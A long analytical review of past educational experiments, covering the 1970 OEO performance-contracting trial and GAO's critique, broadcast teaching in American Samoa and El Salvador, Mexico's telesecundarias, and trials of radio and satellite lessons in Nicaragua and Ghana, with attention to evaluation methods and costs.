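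Many of these faults came from haste. The OEO invited proposals in late April 1970, gave firms two weeks to reply, and chose the districts between 26 May and 19 June, when many teachers were about to leave for the summer. Less than two weeks before school opened in several districts, it hired the company that was to test all 27,000 pupils. In at least nine districts the firms did not have all their materials when term began. Four of the firms later wrote that they had needed four months to get their pupils to where they would normally be in September.

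The first round of testing was chaotic in places. At one site the monitor reported "mass confusion" and widespread cheating, and the pupils had to sit the tests again in October. At another, some pupils slept or marked answers at random, and nobody retested them. The OEO assumed that bad conditions had affected both groups equally. GAO doubted this, with reason. At the end of the year, a hundred of the firm's seventh-graders in one district took the test in a single room, while the control pupils had excellent conditions. In another district, the firm's teachers handed out sweets at the door. The crowding would have lowered the firm's scores and the sweets would have raised them, but the effect on the averages is unknown.

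The remaining quarter of the firms' pay depended on five interim tests of what each firm had been teaching. The firms were to supply three times as many questions as necessary, the testing company was to approve them, and the districts were to pick a third at random. There was no time for any of this, so the firms assembled the tests themselves and gave them or helped to give them. In one district pupils failed fewer than 8 per cent of the mathematics tests in grades 7 to 9, and in another they failed more than 70 per cent. The OEO could not tell whether the teaching differed or only the tests did. The GAO called the interim tests virtually useless for evaluation.

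### What the firms were paid

On the national tests the firms earned 33 per cent of the maximum payment, about $1.1 million out of $3.3 million. On the interim tests, which they had largely written themselves, they earned 73 per cent. The gap is large, though some of it has an innocent explanation, because the two kinds of test measured different things.

After seeing the results, the firms protested that they had lost teaching time to testing, to interruptions such as assemblies and fire drills, and to lessons shorter than an hour. The OEO had earlier rejected this complaint as insignificant. Now it accepted it and raised every pupil's gain with a formula:

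adjusted gain = actual gain × (165 / average days attended) × (60 / minutes per lesson).

GAO gives the example of an imaginary pupil who gained 0.9 grade levels, just short of the guaranteed 1.0, in a district with 40-minute lessons and an average attendance of 134 days. The formula raises the gain from 0.9 to 1.7 and the firm's payment from nothing to $138.75. No educational evidence supported the assumption that learning grows in proportion to minutes of instruction. The formula also compensated the firms for pupils' absences, although in GAO's view the contracts clearly left that risk with the firms.

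The formula was generous even where the firms had lost nothing. The OEO left the first ten days of term out of the attendance count, so the highest possible figure was 155 days, and it treated any lesson longer than 50 minutes as if it had lasted 50. With perfect attendance and full 60-minute lessons, every gain would still have gone up by

(165 / 155) × (60 / 50) = 1.28,

or 28 per cent. Overall the adjustment added about $845,000, or 78 per cent, to what the firms had earned on the national tests.

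In two districts the OEO switched from paying by results to covering the firms' costs for some or all grades, because strikes, hostile teachers and disrupted lessons had prevented the firms from doing their work. One firm received $228,000 for its work in the Bronx, where its pupils' results had earned it about $122,000. By GAO's figures, the six firms together would receive about 71 per cent of the maximum in their contracts, although their pupils' results on both kinds of test had earned only 43 per cent.

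GAO thought many of these adjustments went beyond the terms or intent of the contracts. It also noted that the OEO was inconsistent in how it treated disrupted districts. The OEO paid the firms there on the basis that disruption had kept them from doing their work, but it gave the results from those same districts full weight when it judged whether the firms taught better than schools.

### The dispute over the result

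The OEO replied that it had discussed most of these problems in its own 1972 report, and complained that the auditors had added little and made no recommendations. It also forwarded the opinion of Ellis Page, of the University of Connecticut, that the experiment was possibly the most impressive ever conducted in education. John K. Miller disagreed in the journal that had published Page, arguing that the experiment had failed but performance contracting had not.

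Much of the disagreement is about whether statistics can correct for poorly matched groups. The OEO tried several complex corrections and concluded that the plain averages were no more biased than the corrected ones. GAO held that no known procedure could reliably remove the bias. A 1973 reanalysis expressed more confidence in the methods. After correcting for the imperfect matching and for errors in the first test, it still found that the firms had been unable to produce any great improvement among disadvantaged pupils.

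A rough calculation suggests how much the mismatch could have hidden. In eighth-grade reading the firms' pupils started at 4.8 and the control pupils at 5.6. If both groups had begun first grade at 1.0 and progressed steadily for seven years, they had been gaining

(4.8 − 1.0) / 7 = 0.54 and (5.6 − 1.0) / 7 = 0.66

grade levels a year. With equally good teaching, the control pupils would then have pulled ahead by about another 0.1 during the experiment, and 0.1 is the difference in the table. So the firms may well have taught eighth-grade reading as well as the schools did. But a bias of this size could not have hidden an extra half a grade, let alone made up for the distance between a gain of 0.9 and the 1.5 that some firms had guaranteed.

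GAO was therefore right that the experiment could not show whether the firms were slightly better or slightly worse than schools, or which firm was best. A more modest version of the OEO's conclusion still holds, which is that the firms did not produce the large gains they had promised during a rushed and often hostile first year. The pupils' own progress shows this even without a control group. It would be unfair to conclude that performance contracts cannot work, since the OEO tried them for only one year and GAO found that none of the firms had the proven methods the OEO had originally asked for.

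Evidence from contracts outside the federal experiment is weaker because it rests on the impressions of people close to the schemes. *An Evaluation of Performance Contracting for HEW* (Carpenter, 1971) reviewed eight schemes, including Texarkana's, and reported that pupils seemed more self-reliant and more interested in learning than those in regular classes. Martz interviewed some fifty educators in Michigan, where the state went on paying for contracts after the OEO had stopped. Only 18 per cent reported that pupils had gained a grade or more in reading in a year, though another 40 per cent saw some success. They did not find computers and teaching machines especially useful for reading, because the equipment kept breaking down. They preferred the printed materials and the rewards for good work.

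### Paying by test score

A test that decides a firm's pay has to match what the firm teaches, but not too closely. In Texarkana the lessons matched the test so closely that the scores meant little. *Case Studies in Educational Performance Contracting* (Carpenter, 1971) found the opposite problem in Norfolk, Virginia, where results were disappointing partly because teachers had worked on vocabulary and word recognition while the test emphasised comprehension. Norfolk still planned to adopt the approach for all its remedial reading classes because it cost about 25 per cent less than the city's other federally funded reading courses.

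Checking the firms' results was expensive. The OEO's testing company had agreed to do the work for about $614,000, but the bill came to $1.08 million, more than a third of what the six firms were to receive for teaching. A single school district could hardly have afforded similar testing.

The OEO was also in a weak position when the firms disputed their pay, because it had advanced them about $3.25 million during the year and only one of the six had managed to buy a bond guaranteeing repayment. One firm was already running at a loss when the OEO chose it, and another had an income of less than $10,000 from other customers. Holding such firms to their results would have meant demanding back money they did not have. GAO noted that a higher payment to one of them apparently reduced the amount the government would have to write off. Much of the risk that payment by results is supposed to put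 on the supplier had therefore returned to the public before anyone marked the final tests.

Teachers' unions had opposed performance contracting. The Albert Shanker Institute's *Performance Contracting* (1971) contains an argument from January 1971, halfway through the experiment, that the contracts lacked adequate controls and that officials had proclaimed the results in advance, so the programme was "doomed to succeed". The complaint about controls was sound, but the prediction was wrong. About a year later the OEO publicly declared the experiment a failure, which government agencies seldom do with their own projects.

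American districts have recently returned to the idea, now called outcomes-based contracting. KQED's *How Can Schools Ensure Their Vendors Deliver Results For Students?* explains that only part of a supplier's pay now depends on results, which makes an all-or-nothing dispute less likely. The research organisation WestEd evaluated the approach in eight districts in four states. It compared pupils who had scored just low enough to qualify for tutoring or software with pupils who had scored slightly too high, a much closer match than the OEO had. According to FutureEd, WestEd could do this for only 4 of the 10 schemes it had hoped to study. Three raised achievement, and the fourth, an online tutoring programme meant to last most of the school year, ran for about two months. The districts had also received coaching, and the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Proof Points* (2026) acknowledges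 that the evaluation could not separate the effect of the contracts from that of the coaching.

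## Television as the main teacher in American Samoa and El Salvador

Five years before Texarkana signed its contract, the federal government began a more drastic experiment in American Samoa, a group of small Pacific islands with about 20,000 people. From October 1964, its public schools taught the main lessons by television. Samoan teachers stayed in the classrooms to prepare pupils for the broadcasts and drill them afterwards. El Salvador began a similar but larger scheme in 1969. Wilbur Schramm, the communications researcher who had counted the comparisons of programmed instruction, evaluated both schemes and had also done much to promote the idea behind them.

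### Samoan schools before television

Few teachers in American Samoa had much schooling. Time's *Growing Up in Samoa*, published two months after the launch, put most of the 300 teachers at the level of an American fifth-grader. None had a mainland teaching certificate, according to Hack Education, Watters's blog on education technology. Official policy required lessons in English, which many teachers spoke badly. Most village schools were single rooms with thatched roofs and no walls, and their textbooks were mainland cast-offs about snow and railways. In 1959–60 the territory spent $50 on each pupil, about a tenth of the mainland average.

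H. Rex Lee, who became governor in 1961, believed in television. He had taken a French course on television, and his daughter had learned to type from one. He obtained $40,000 from Congress for a feasibility study and asked the National Association of Educational Broadcasters to carry it out. In January 1962 the association recommended television as the main form of teaching. It also recommended new schools, a curriculum about Samoa, and English as a second language for children who could already read Samoan. It wanted at least a year of planning before the changeover.

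USAID, the American foreign aid agency, later described two alternatives to television. Hiring teachers from the mainland would have been expensive and would have displaced Samoan teachers, who had high standing in their villages. Young Samoans sent to train in the United States would not have been ready until the mid-1970s. According to Hack Education, nobody really considered either option.

Training teachers would have been slow. Working Samoan teachers who later took degree courses from the University of Hawai‘i needed six years on average to finish, and 155 graduated between 1983 and 1999, according to Educational Perspectives' *Teaching and Teacher Education in American Samoa* (2006). Until 1995, nearly all the graduates left the classroom for administrative jobs within two years. But teachers who began training in 1962 would have been ready about when the high schools gave up television.

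### A school day built around broadcasts

Lee thought the islands had waited long enough, and in his hurry he gave up the planning year. In 1965 the director of education said in National Educational Television's *TV in Samoa* that his staff had three months to write a curriculum and that "time is a luxury". Engineers put the transmitter on a 1,600-foot mountain ridge, which they reached at first by riding in an oil drum on a cable. When the broadcasts began, only four of the 26 new schools were complete. High schools joined a year later.

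In September 1965, pupils in grades 7 and 8 had this timetable, which Hack Education reproduces:

| Broadcast | Time | Follow-up in class |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8:00–8:20 | 25 minutes |
| Sound drill and oral English | 8:50–9:10 | None |
| Language arts | 9:15–9:35 | None |
| Science or hygiene | 10:15–10:35 | 25 minutes |
| Oral English | 11:45–12:00 | None |
| Social studies or show-and-tell | 12:40–1:00 | 30 minutes, including dismissal |

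The broadcasts took up a little under a third of the school day, 115 minutes out of six hours, and preparation for the next broadcast filled much of the rest. A printed guide set out what the teacher should do before, during and after each broadcast. If half the class had not understood the mathematics by 8:45, the teacher still had to move on, because the English lesson would start at 8:50 in every school on the islands. Villages had mostly run their own schools before television, and teachers resented losing control of their lessons.

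The fixed timetable helped keep schools open and attended. *Time* reported that before television, a teacher with personal business might close the school for the day, but that attendance at schools with broadcasts was close to perfect. Television also helped bring the remote Manu‘a islands their first high school. Its principal told John Griffin, a Honolulu journalist, that a small island could now offer the same programme as the capital. But *Coming of Age Via ETV* (Griffin, 1968) also reports that a teacher there complained that lessons had to aim at the average of thousands of pupils and could not suit the weaker ones.

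Griffin also quotes Harry Skornia, who had led the broadcasters' association when it began organising the project. Skornia visited in 1967 and was shocked to see children sitting with folded hands hour after hour. He still called the project a great success as a demonstration of television, but he wanted to add teaching machines so pupils could do some work alone.

### Six thousand programmes a year

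The station made about 170 new programmes a week and repeated about 50 from the year before, which came to more than 6,100 school broadcasts a year. Not even the largest commercial stations in the United States made local programmes at anything like this rate. Each studio teacher was responsible for 10 to 15 programmes a week, or two or three every working day. With about 180 hours of studio time a week, each new programme got

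180 × 60 / 170 = 64 minutes

in the studio, and the programme itself ran for about 19 of them. That left little time to rehearse or to record a poor explanation again. The worksheets often reached classrooms long after the lesson.

Staff usually erased the lesson tapes right after broadcast to reuse them, and after about seven years they had kept only nine complete courses, according to USAID. Most Samoan lessons were therefore made in a hurry and shown once, to perhaps one or two thousand children, so broadcasting lost much of its economic advantage.

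Language restricted the lessons further. Contrary to the feasibility study, the planners made English the language of instruction after third grade. Studio teachers in every subject could then use only words the English course had already introduced at that grade level. A science teacher who needed the word "evaporate" had to wait until the English course reached it.

Niger's television project, also launched in 1964, was much smaller and more careful. A French-funded team broadcast to 22 one-room schools, where the supervising adults were mostly young men with six years of schooling and three months of training. The team revised 80 per cent of the programmes in the first year. After the third year, 96 per cent of the pupils passed a French comprehension test, and USAID says ordinary classes did much worse. But the studio employed about 120 people for some 800 pupils, and Niger never expanded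 the scheme.

### What was known about the results

President Lyndon Johnson stopped in American Samoa in October 1966, two years after the first broadcast. In *Remarks Upon Arrival at Tafuna International Airport, Pago Pago, American Samoa*, Johnson (1966) said that Samoan children were "learning twice as fast as they once did". He added that the world had only a fraction of the teachers it needed and that Samoa had met this problem through television. He cited no evidence for either statement. One of his sources was the head of the United States Information Agency, who had helped to inaugurate the system.

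The "twice as fast" claim was a flattering guess. To check it, officials would have needed to know how much pupils learned in a year before October 1964 and then to give the same tests again under television, but they had no such baseline. The surviving records were some test scores from 1932, 1935 and 1950, and a few from 1962 to 1964 that someone had apparently copied from documents since lost.

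The later test results were mixed. According to USAID, by about 1971 pupils were entering ninth grade with higher scores each year, and those who had spent longest under the new system did best. But the average high-school graduate was still about five years behind mainland graduates on a mainland test. The pupils with the most years of television had also begun learning English under it at the youngest age, which probably helped. New buildings, school lunches and closer supervision of teachers, introduced in the same years, may have raised scores too. After nine years, Schramm's *ITV in American Samoa* found too little data for a satisfactory evaluation. It reported some improvement in English, but the pupils performed about as well as those in second-language schools elsewhere, and the cost per pupil was very high.

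Nobody systematically asked pupils and teachers for their opinions until 1972, when 70.6 per cent of fifth-graders but only 23.5 per cent of twelfth-graders said they learned better with television. This is a difference between age groups, so it does not show that individual pupils changed their minds. The twelfth-graders had started school before television arrived, and their complaints may partly reflect the bad years of the changeover. Even so, the planners could have learned about the problems in the high schools from a survey in 1965 or 1966, while they had time to change course.

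Schramm re-examined the evidence in *Bold Experiment* (1981), written with Lyle Nelson and Mere Betham, a former director of education in the territory. They pieced together the scores they could find and concluded that these showed neither success nor failure, only that television "did not accomplish the expected miracle". Hack Education also reports their argument that excitement about television persuaded Congress to spend more on Samoan schools. Spending rose from $50 a pupil in 1961 to $1,041 in 1980, far faster than American prices, which nearly tripled. The extra money, which had nothing to do with the lessons, may have been television's most valuable effect.

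### From compulsory to optional

Lee left in 1967. His successor, Owen Aspinall, told Griffin that he was "not too disappointed" with television but thought the lack of vocational education had been a drastic mistake. By about 1971, a political campaign was calling for television to be removed from schools. People blamed television for teachers' low pay and for the poor results of Samoan graduates at mainland colleges. USAID considered this unfair because the school system had many other faults, though Samoans had earlier heard television praised as the answer to nearly all of them.

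In 1973 policy makers involved teachers, principals and pupils in planning courses and let teachers decide whether to use a broadcast. By 1975 the high schools used no broadcasts. By 1979 the studio was making only one series, and teachers who used television treated it as a supplement.

The teachers were less hostile by then than this decline suggests. For *A Study Of The Attitudes Of Public School Teachers Toward Instructional Television*, Faleali‘i (1976) surveyed all 350 teachers in the territory and received 240 usable replies. The teachers generally accepted television as a way to teach pupils and train teachers, and did not see it as a threat to their jobs. Television had become established in the elementary schools but not in the secondary schools. Teachers could already ignore the broadcasts when they answered, so the survey is weak evidence of how they had felt when television was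 compulsory. It does suggest that many of them objected more to the control than to the programmes.

### From Samoa to El Salvador

The month after he returned from Samoa, Johnson appointed a task force on educational television in poorer countries, and it recommended a pilot project in El Salvador. In 1968 he visited the country, promised a loan of $1.9 million and a grant of $700,000, and said that El Salvador would repeat and improve on what Samoa had achieved. Reports written mainly by Schramm had persuaded Johnson that the Samoan project was a success. The American aid agency then hired a Stanford University team, led by Schramm, to evaluate the Salvadoran project.

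American Samoa's project was seen as a success and helped to bring American money to El Salvador's, but the Salvadoran government already wanted television. Walter Béneke, its ambassador to Japan, admired Japanese educational broadcasts and had pressed for something similar since 1961. As minister of education he led a reform with eleven parts, including a new curriculum, retrained teachers, new classrooms and free schooling in grades 7 to 9. Television accounted for half of the reform's budget between 1966 and 1970. Only about a fifth of the country's teachers had training suited to the level they taught, so without television most pupils would have been taught by an underqualified teacher.

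El Salvador avoided several of Samoa's mistakes. Its studio started in February 1969 with 32 seventh-grade classes, so that staff could learn on a small scale. Each lesson began with at least ten minutes of introduction from the class's own teacher, followed by a 20-minute broadcast and then questions and discussion. After a first short course, teachers retrained for nine months on full pay. From 1970, the team tested pupils on the broadcasts in two subjects and got the results to the studio within three days. Even so, the eighth-grade programmes suffered when the curriculum came late and staff worked twelve-hour days to keep up.

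### What the Stanford team found

The researchers tested pupils in mathematics, science and social studies, observed lessons, and surveyed pupils, parents and teachers. At the end of the 1969 school year, pupils in the television classes scored about 20 per cent higher than those in traditional classes on questions common to the old and new curricula. Rich and poor pupils, and those in towns and villages, gained about the same number of points. Fewer pupils in television classes failed or dropped out.

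The 20 per cent advantage reflects the whole reform, because the television classes also had retrained teachers and new materials. To isolate television's effect, the team followed control classes that had every part of the reform except television. The television classes did only slightly better than these, and USAID called the attempts to separate out television's effect "inconclusive". A minister with a tight budget might have concluded that the retraining and workbooks were worth buying without the television, which cost as much as everything else combined. Supporters replied that television had pushed the ministry into making the other changes. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics that pupils' test results could not settle.

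Later findings were similar. Ingle (1973), in *Television and Educational Reform in El Salvador*, reported that general ability and reading scores rose in the fourth year, with little difference between the groups compared. *Instructional television in the educational reform of El Salvador* reported that pupils' attitudes were very favourable and teachers' attitudes generally favourable, and noted an "apparent cost effectiveness".

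The claim about costs was the weakest. Carnoy and Levin (1975), in *Evaluation of Educational Media*, pointed out that a cost study for the aid agency had treated capital as free. A reanalysis that added the missing items found that the study had understated the average cost by almost 50 per cent. Operating cost per pupil in fact rose by at least 13 per cent, before counting equipment or buildings.

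Carnoy and Levin, who also worked at Stanford, complained more broadly that the few agencies that planned and paid for most of these projects kept hiring the same evaluators, who came to know the staff well and share their hopes. These evaluators seldom falsified anything but tended to give the technology the benefit of the doubt. For example, Robert Hornik, a member of the Salvadoran team, called the gains of the television classes large, although his measure only ranked pupils against each other and so could not show the size of the gains. Carnoy and Levin admitted that they were sceptics and that sceptics have the opposite bias.

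The Stanford team still deserves a good deal of credit. Unlike Samoa and Roanoke's pilot, it had baseline tests and a control group that got every part of the reform except television. It published the result that least supported its sponsors' case. It also warned that pupils' ambitions exceeded the jobs available. Almost 40 per cent of the seventh- and eighth-graders wanted to enter a profession, while 1 per cent of their fathers had done so. Schramm's stake in the method shows mostly in the team's questions, which were much more about whether the reform worked than about how it affected teachers.

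### Teachers' strikes and the end of the broadcasts

El Salvador had a military government that treated organised opposition as communism. Its teachers had begun to form a union in 1963, before the reform, and first went on strike in 1968 over benefits and respect. The reform then gave them new grievances. Free schooling raised enrolment in grades 7 to 9 by 35 per cent, so schools began to work in two shifts, and many teachers taught each day's lessons twice for little extra pay. Nobody had consulted them about the changes. Some union leaders suspected the government planned to stop training teachers and put one adult in charge of several classes with television sets.

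The extra work was part of the financial plan. Three of Schramm's doctoral students wrote that the ministry had offset some of the cost of television by increasing teachers' hours and class sizes. A ministry could make the same saving without television, since it comes from teachers doing more work.

In 1971 the teachers struck again, and only 5 of the 45 schools that the Stanford team was monitoring operated as usual. The broadcasts continued, and the strikers took this as proof that the government thought it could manage without them. Police and paramilitaries attacked the union's supporters, and a union member was murdered that August. The Stanford reports described the strikes as resistance that a determined minister had overcome. They also presented it as a benefit that the classroom teacher's word was "no longer the only word". But former teachers remembered pupils comparing them with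 a well-dressed expert on the screen who never seemed to be wrong, and blaming them for whatever the broadcast had failed to explain.

Some teachers disengaged from the televised lessons. In 1976, a doctoral student watched a teacher switch on the set five minutes late and then sit writing in a notebook during the lesson, while pupils carried benches in and out and two swept the floor.

The union's dispute with the government was older than the television scheme, and the government's violence did far more than the timetable to radicalise teachers, so television should not be blamed for the strikes or the civil war that followed. But the scheme needed a willing teacher in every classroom, and it could not do well while the state was fighting teachers. The team's tests of pupils were not designed to detect this problem. In 1979 Schramm reread the book in which he had urged poor countries to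 use mass media for development, and wrote that he should have been more sceptical about applying the Western model to them.

The ministry gradually abandoned the broadcasts in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as sets broke down and guerrillas bombed the transmission towers. Mexico's television schools, which also dated from the 1960s, kept operating.

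## Broadcast lessons in rural schools in Mexico, Nicaragua, Ghana and China

Mexico opened its first television schools, called telesecundarias, in 1968. It could not find enough qualified secondary teachers willing to work in remote areas, and the children there who had finished primary school lived too far apart to fill ordinary secondary schools. Mexico's scheme kept growing, unlike those in American Samoa and El Salvador. About 1.4 million pupils, roughly a fifth of all those in grades 7 to 9, now attend a telesecundaria.

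The evidence from Mexico is also better. *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations* (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025) measured the years of schooling and earnings of adults who had grown up while telesecundarias were spreading. *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* (Borghesan and Vasey, 2024) compared what pupils learned in telesecundarias and in ordinary secondary schools. Without telesecundarias, most pupils in the first study would not have gone to secondary school at all, while most in the second would have gone to an ordinary one.

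### One teacher for every subject

A telesecundaria is a school that pupils attend in person every day. In each subject they typically watch a 15-minute broadcast and then do 35 minutes of classwork with their teacher. The broadcasts for the three grades are staggered, so one begins as another ends. Pupils have a reference book and a printed study guide with questions and group activities, and the teacher has a guide that matches the broadcasts. One teacher teaches the class every subject, answers questions and marks the homework and exams. In an ordinary Mexican secondary school, six to eight specialists would share this work.

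The arrangement suits small places. The average telesecundaria has 76 pupils, while ordinary secondary schools have nearly 400. With one teacher per grade, a school of 76 needs three teachers, or one for every 25 pupils. If it used seven subject specialists instead, it would have one for every 11 or so pupils, and it would first have to persuade all seven to move to the village. The administrative cost per pupil is about half that of an ordinary school. Mexico saves this money by employing fewer teachers, but teachers' pay still accounts for most of the schools' running costs.

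Mexico also spends far more care on each broadcast than American Samoa could. Borghesan and Vasey report that a 15-minute lesson typically takes twenty days to produce and costs $30,000 to $50,000. Mexico can afford this because each lesson reaches a whole grade across the country. If 1.4 million pupils are spread evenly over three grades, the cost of even an expensive lesson is

$50,000 / 467,000 = $0.11

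per pupil the first time it is shown, and less with every repeat.

### Schools where there had been none

About 13,000 telesecundarias opened between 1980 and 2000. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola could not simply compare places with and without them, because the schools mostly went to poor rural areas. They used the dates of the openings instead. For each municipality, an area rather like an American county, they calculated

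density = 50 × number of telesecundarias / number of children aged 12 to 14,

using 50 because a new school had roughly that many places. They then found the year in which a municipality's density rose above the median for the whole sample. About half of the 2,325 municipalities crossed this line. People who were 16 or older at the time had usually left school and could hardly benefit, while younger children could. The 2010 census showed how both groups had fared as adults.

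The method, called difference-in-differences, is easiest to follow with invented figures. Suppose that in municipalities that crossed the line, 40 per cent of the older group and 60 per cent of the younger group finished ninth grade. Elsewhere the share rose from 60 to 72 per cent over the same years. The estimated effect of the new schools is

(60 − 40) − (72 − 60) = 8 percentage points,

because a rise of 12 points would probably have happened anyway.

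Eight points is also what Fabregas and Navarro-Sola actually found. Their main estimates were:

| Outcome in adulthood | Average | Change with many telesecundarias |
|---|---|---|
| Finished primary school | 85% | +4 points |
| Finished lower secondary school (grade 9) | 63% | +8 points |
| Years of schooling | 9.2 | +0.4 |
| In work | 66% | +3 points |
| Monthly earnings | 3,110 pesos | +365 pesos (about $30) |

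Hourly earnings rose by 8 per cent. These figures are averages for everyone of the right age in the municipality, including people who went to another school or to none, so those who attended a telesecundaria probably gained considerably more. Primary graduation rose too, probably because children have more reason to finish sixth grade if there is a seventh grade to go to.

Most of the pupils would otherwise have had no secondary education. Among the most agricultural fifth of municipalities, fewer than 20 per cent had an ordinary secondary school in 1980. Enrolment records from the 1990s suggest that about two thirds of the children affected would not have enrolled anywhere without the new schools. Up to a third may have moved from ordinary schools, though that figure is very uncertain. The share who would not have enrolled was probably larger in the 1980s, when there were fewer ordinary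 schools. The gains therefore come mainly from having a secondary school, with a building, books and a teacher as well as a television. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola could not tell how much the broadcasts contributed beyond making it possible to run the school with so few teachers.

Municipalities that opened many telesecundarias might have been improving anyway. Primary graduation was already following a different trend there before the schools arrived, so the researchers assumed that each municipality would otherwise have continued along its own straight-line trend. They saw little sign of this problem in lower-secondary graduation, which makes that result the most secure. They also measured exposure and averaged the age groups in four different ways. Monthly earnings clearly rose in all four, but hourly earnings clearly rose in only two, so the hourly result is less certain. The census records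 where adults live, and some will have moved since childhood, but a smaller survey that asked people where they had lived at 14 gave a similar effect on graduation.

Pupils gained about 0.3 years of schooling both in farming areas and in areas with more varied jobs, but their monthly earnings rose by 121 pesos in farming areas and 403 pesos in the others. Even so, Fabregas and Navarro-Sola estimate that benefits across the country were at least 3.4 times the costs, which include the earnings pupils gave up to attend class.

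They also applied the method to ordinary secondary schools that opened in the same period. One more school per 50 children raised lower-secondary graduation by 13 percentage points if it was a telesecundaria and 11 if it was an ordinary school. But the ordinary school added 1.2 years of schooling, compared with 0.4 for the telesecundaria, and raised monthly earnings by more than twice as much. Telesecundarias had little effect on graduation from upper secondary school (grades 10 to 12), probably because there were few upper secondary schools nearby. Ordinary schools tended to open in richer places with more options for further schooling, so this comparison is a poor test of which kind teaches better.

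### Telesecundarias compared with ordinary schools

Borghesan and Vasey followed 118,526 pupils who were in their last year of primary school in 2007–08. They took national tests in mathematics and Spanish that year and the next, and the results did not affect their grades. The pupils who went on to telesecundarias started 0.39 SD behind in mathematics and 0.47 SD behind in Spanish. After one year they had made up nearly all of the mathematics gap and more than half of the Spanish gap.

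Families who chose telesecundarias, however, might have differed from other families in ways that also affected their children's progress. Borghesan and Vasey therefore compared the distance from each pupil's primary school to the nearest telesecundaria with the distance to the nearest ordinary secondary school. Each kilometre by which this comparison favoured the telesecundaria raised the chance that a pupil would attend one by about 3 percentage points. If two pupils have the same earlier scores and similar families, and one goes to a telesecundaria only because it is closer, any difference in their later scores should be due to the schools.

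On this evidence, a year at a telesecundaria instead of an ordinary school would raise the average pupil's score by 35.0 points in mathematics (0.35 SD) and 22.5 points in Spanish (0.23 SD). These are large effects for one year, but "the average pupil" here means the average of everyone in the sample, and most of the sample attended ordinary schools. The estimated gain in mathematics was 27.4 points for pupils who did attend telesecundarias, about 18 per cent of the total, and 36.6 points for those who did not. Weighting the two groups by size gives

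0.176 × 27.4 + 0.824 × 36.6 = 35.0.

The headline figure is therefore largely a prediction about pupils who never attended a telesecundaria. Pupils who did attend gained 0.27 SD in mathematics and 0.19 SD in Spanish. These gains are the better guide to what the existing schools achieve.

The method works only if distance has no other connection with pupils' progress. In one of several checks, Borghesan and Vasey found that, after allowing for family background and the size of the municipality, pupils who lived nearer to a telesecundaria had almost the same primary-school scores as those who lived farther away. This supports the assumption but cannot rule out every hidden difference. The sample also leaves out some of the pupils who matter most in a teacher shortage. It excludes children who left school after sixth grade, those without both kinds of school within 20 kilometres, and those in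 Guerrero, Michoacán and Oaxaca, where teachers' unions had opposed the tests.

In an earlier draft, Borghesan and Vasey suggested that a generalist with a television did better than a team of specialists because many of the specialists were poorly trained or often absent. Only 56 per cent of head teachers surveyed said that teacher absence was rarely or never a problem, and those at ordinary schools complained of it much more than those at telesecundarias. The broadcasts also keep to a national timetable, so classes finish the course, while an ordinary class may fall behind and never cover some of the material in the test. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from covering more of the syllabus, which is a real benefit, but one that a well-run ordinary school could match.

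### Evidence from Nicaragua, Ghana and China

Both Mexican studies rely on statistical corrections because the schools were not randomly assigned. Researchers did run randomised trials of broadcast lessons in Nicaragua and Ghana, but in primary schools that already had teachers.

The Nicaraguan project taught mathematics by radio. *The Nicaragua Radio Mathematics Project* reports that its staff met some scepticism about whether this was possible, but hoped that radio's low cost would make it better value than even well-trained teachers. The first-grade course had 150 half-hour programmes. They contained very little explanation, and pupils had to answer about four times a minute, aloud or on a worksheet. This pace resembles that of programmed instruction, except that a pupil who was stuck could not pause the broadcast. After each broadcast, the class teacher taught a follow-up lesson from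 a printed guide.

*Formal Evaluation of the 1976 First-Grade Instructional Program*, by Searle, Matthews and colleagues, describes the main trial. They randomly assigned schools in three departments to radio or ordinary lessons and studied one first-grade class from each, 30 with radio and 24 without. Teachers in the radio classes had six hours of training and then almost no supervision. At the end of the year, the radio pupils answered 65.6 per cent of the test questions correctly and the others 40.6 per cent. The radio average includes 11 classes that used the broadcasts only irregularly, so it fairly represents what happens when a school is offered the lessons.

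The gap of 25 percentage points is huge, but the test was not independent. The project's staff wrote it, mainly to cover what the radio course taught. Results by topic give some idea of how much this mattered:

| Topic | In the radio lessons? | Radio classes, % correct | Other classes, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral subtraction | Yes | 67.4 | 28.8 |
| Numbers and counting | Yes | 63.2 | 46.5 |
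| Comparing sizes and weights | No | 86.6 | 64.6 |
| Multiplication | No | 29.6 | 27.8 |
| Geometry (one question) | No | 66.5 | 79.1 |

Radio pupils did no better in multiplication and worse in geometry, which is consistent with their having learned what the broadcasts taught. Their lead in comparing sizes and weights is harder to explain, since the broadcasts didn't cover these topics and the two groups had similar scores on a test of basic concepts at the start of the year. Practice with the test format may explain it, because the final test used tape-recorded instructions and the radio pupils had spent a year following a recorded voice with pencils in hand. They also had worksheets, while an earlier survey of 28 ordinary mathematics classes had found pupils using textbooks in only one. The trial is strong evidence that the whole package taught first-grade arithmetic better than ordinary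 lessons, but the true advantage was probably smaller than 25 points, and some of it may have come from the worksheets.

Ghana's trial used a much more independent test. Johnston and Ksoll (2017), in *Effectiveness of Interactive Satellite-Transmitted Instruction*, randomly chose 70 of 147 rural primary schools to receive live lessons from a studio in Accra. Each school got solar panels, a satellite link, a projector, a webcam and microphones, so pupils and the studio teacher could see and talk to each other. One studio teacher typically taught about 12 classrooms at once. Pupils had an hour of mathematics and an hour of English every day in the first full year, but the organisers later cut the lessons to two or three days a week. The schools' own teachers stayed in the room to run the class, give marks and take over when the equipment failed.

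Over two years, the satellite lessons raised mathematics scores on an adapted international test by 0.23 SD. Nearly all of this gain came in the first year, and pupils who left the programme after that year still had the gain a year later. In English, pupils became much faster at naming letters (0.82 SD) and somewhat better at reading single words (0.17 SD), but on average they read passages no more fluently. Girls also had daily after-school lessons on health and confidence, and the researchers could not separate the effect of these from that of the rest of the programme. But boys, who had nothing similar until monthly sessions in the second year, gained about as much, so the after-school lessons probably did not cause the gains.

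Johnston and Ksoll found no difference between the two groups of schools in pupils' attendance or in the time spent on teaching. They concluded that the satellite classes had either better teaching or more of it at once. While the studio teacher was on screen, the teacher in the room spent more than half the time teaching or managing the class, perhaps helping a child who was lost, so each class in effect had two teachers. The trial therefore supports broadcasts only when there is also an active teacher in the room. The comparison schools were also weak. More than half of Ghana's primary teachers had no professional training, and teachers missed an average of 27 per cent of school days.

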